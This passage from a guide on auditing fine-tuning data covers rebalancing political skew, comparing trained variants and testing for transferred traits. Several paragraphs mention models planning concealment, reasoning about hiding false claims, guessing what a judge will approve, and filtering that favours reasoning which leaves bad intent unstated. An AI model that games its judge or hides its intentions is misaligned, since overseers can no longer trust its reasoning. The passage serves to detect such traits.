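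A developer can correct the balance later, but how easily depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues started from 11 versions of the Llama model, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. More fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to move back. A developer who trains on pairs should therefore balance the recommendations from the start.

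### Checking for traits the judge did not score

A developer can first read a random sample of the kept answers, including any reasoning that will go into the training data. A language model can then count features across the whole set, such as plans to conceal something, hostility towards one party, or attempts to guess what the judge will approve. The developer should compare these counts with those for answers that the same model wrote without guidance. If a quarter of the guided answers contain reasoning about whether to hide the false claims, but only 2% of the unguided ones do, the guidance has added something that can't be seen from the verdicts.

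Dropping those answers should help, but perhaps only partly. The researchers in the coding experiment predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. They expected a smaller reduction in GPT-4o-mini because it had written the data and so might also pick up hidden traces. Repeatedly filtering the reasoning can also favour reasoning that leaves a bad intention unstated.

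Comparing several trained models can show where an unwanted trait comes from. The developer can train one version on the full text, including the reasoning, and another on the final answers alone, using the same prompts and number of examples. If only the first version develops the trait, it probably comes from the reasoning. If both do, it comes from the answers or from some more general effect of the training. A third version, trained with the guidance left in the prompt, shows whether removing the guidance caused the change. If the developer suspects the judge, the most direct comparison is with a version trained on another judge's picks from the same candidates.

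The tests should include topics that the training data did not cover. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a student model picks up its teacher's preference for one city, animal or colour, its preference for similar ones tends to rise too, often by more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. A developer who has trained a model on workplace dilemmas could therefore ask it about family disputes, medical choices and politics, and compare its answers with the original model's. Nief and colleagues' results are a reason to run these tests with both the training system prompt and the ones users will encounter, since a trait may appear under one prompt and not another.

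To measure the spread of views, the developer should sample perhaps 50 answers to each contested question from the model before and after training, and count the recommendations. Looking only at the most common answer would hide a shift from 55% to 95% in favour of reporting the friend. The developer should also reword the questions and, where they list options, change their order. If the recommendations have become more one-sided and the evaluators' views give no reason for it, the developer can rebalance the kept answers and train again from the original model.
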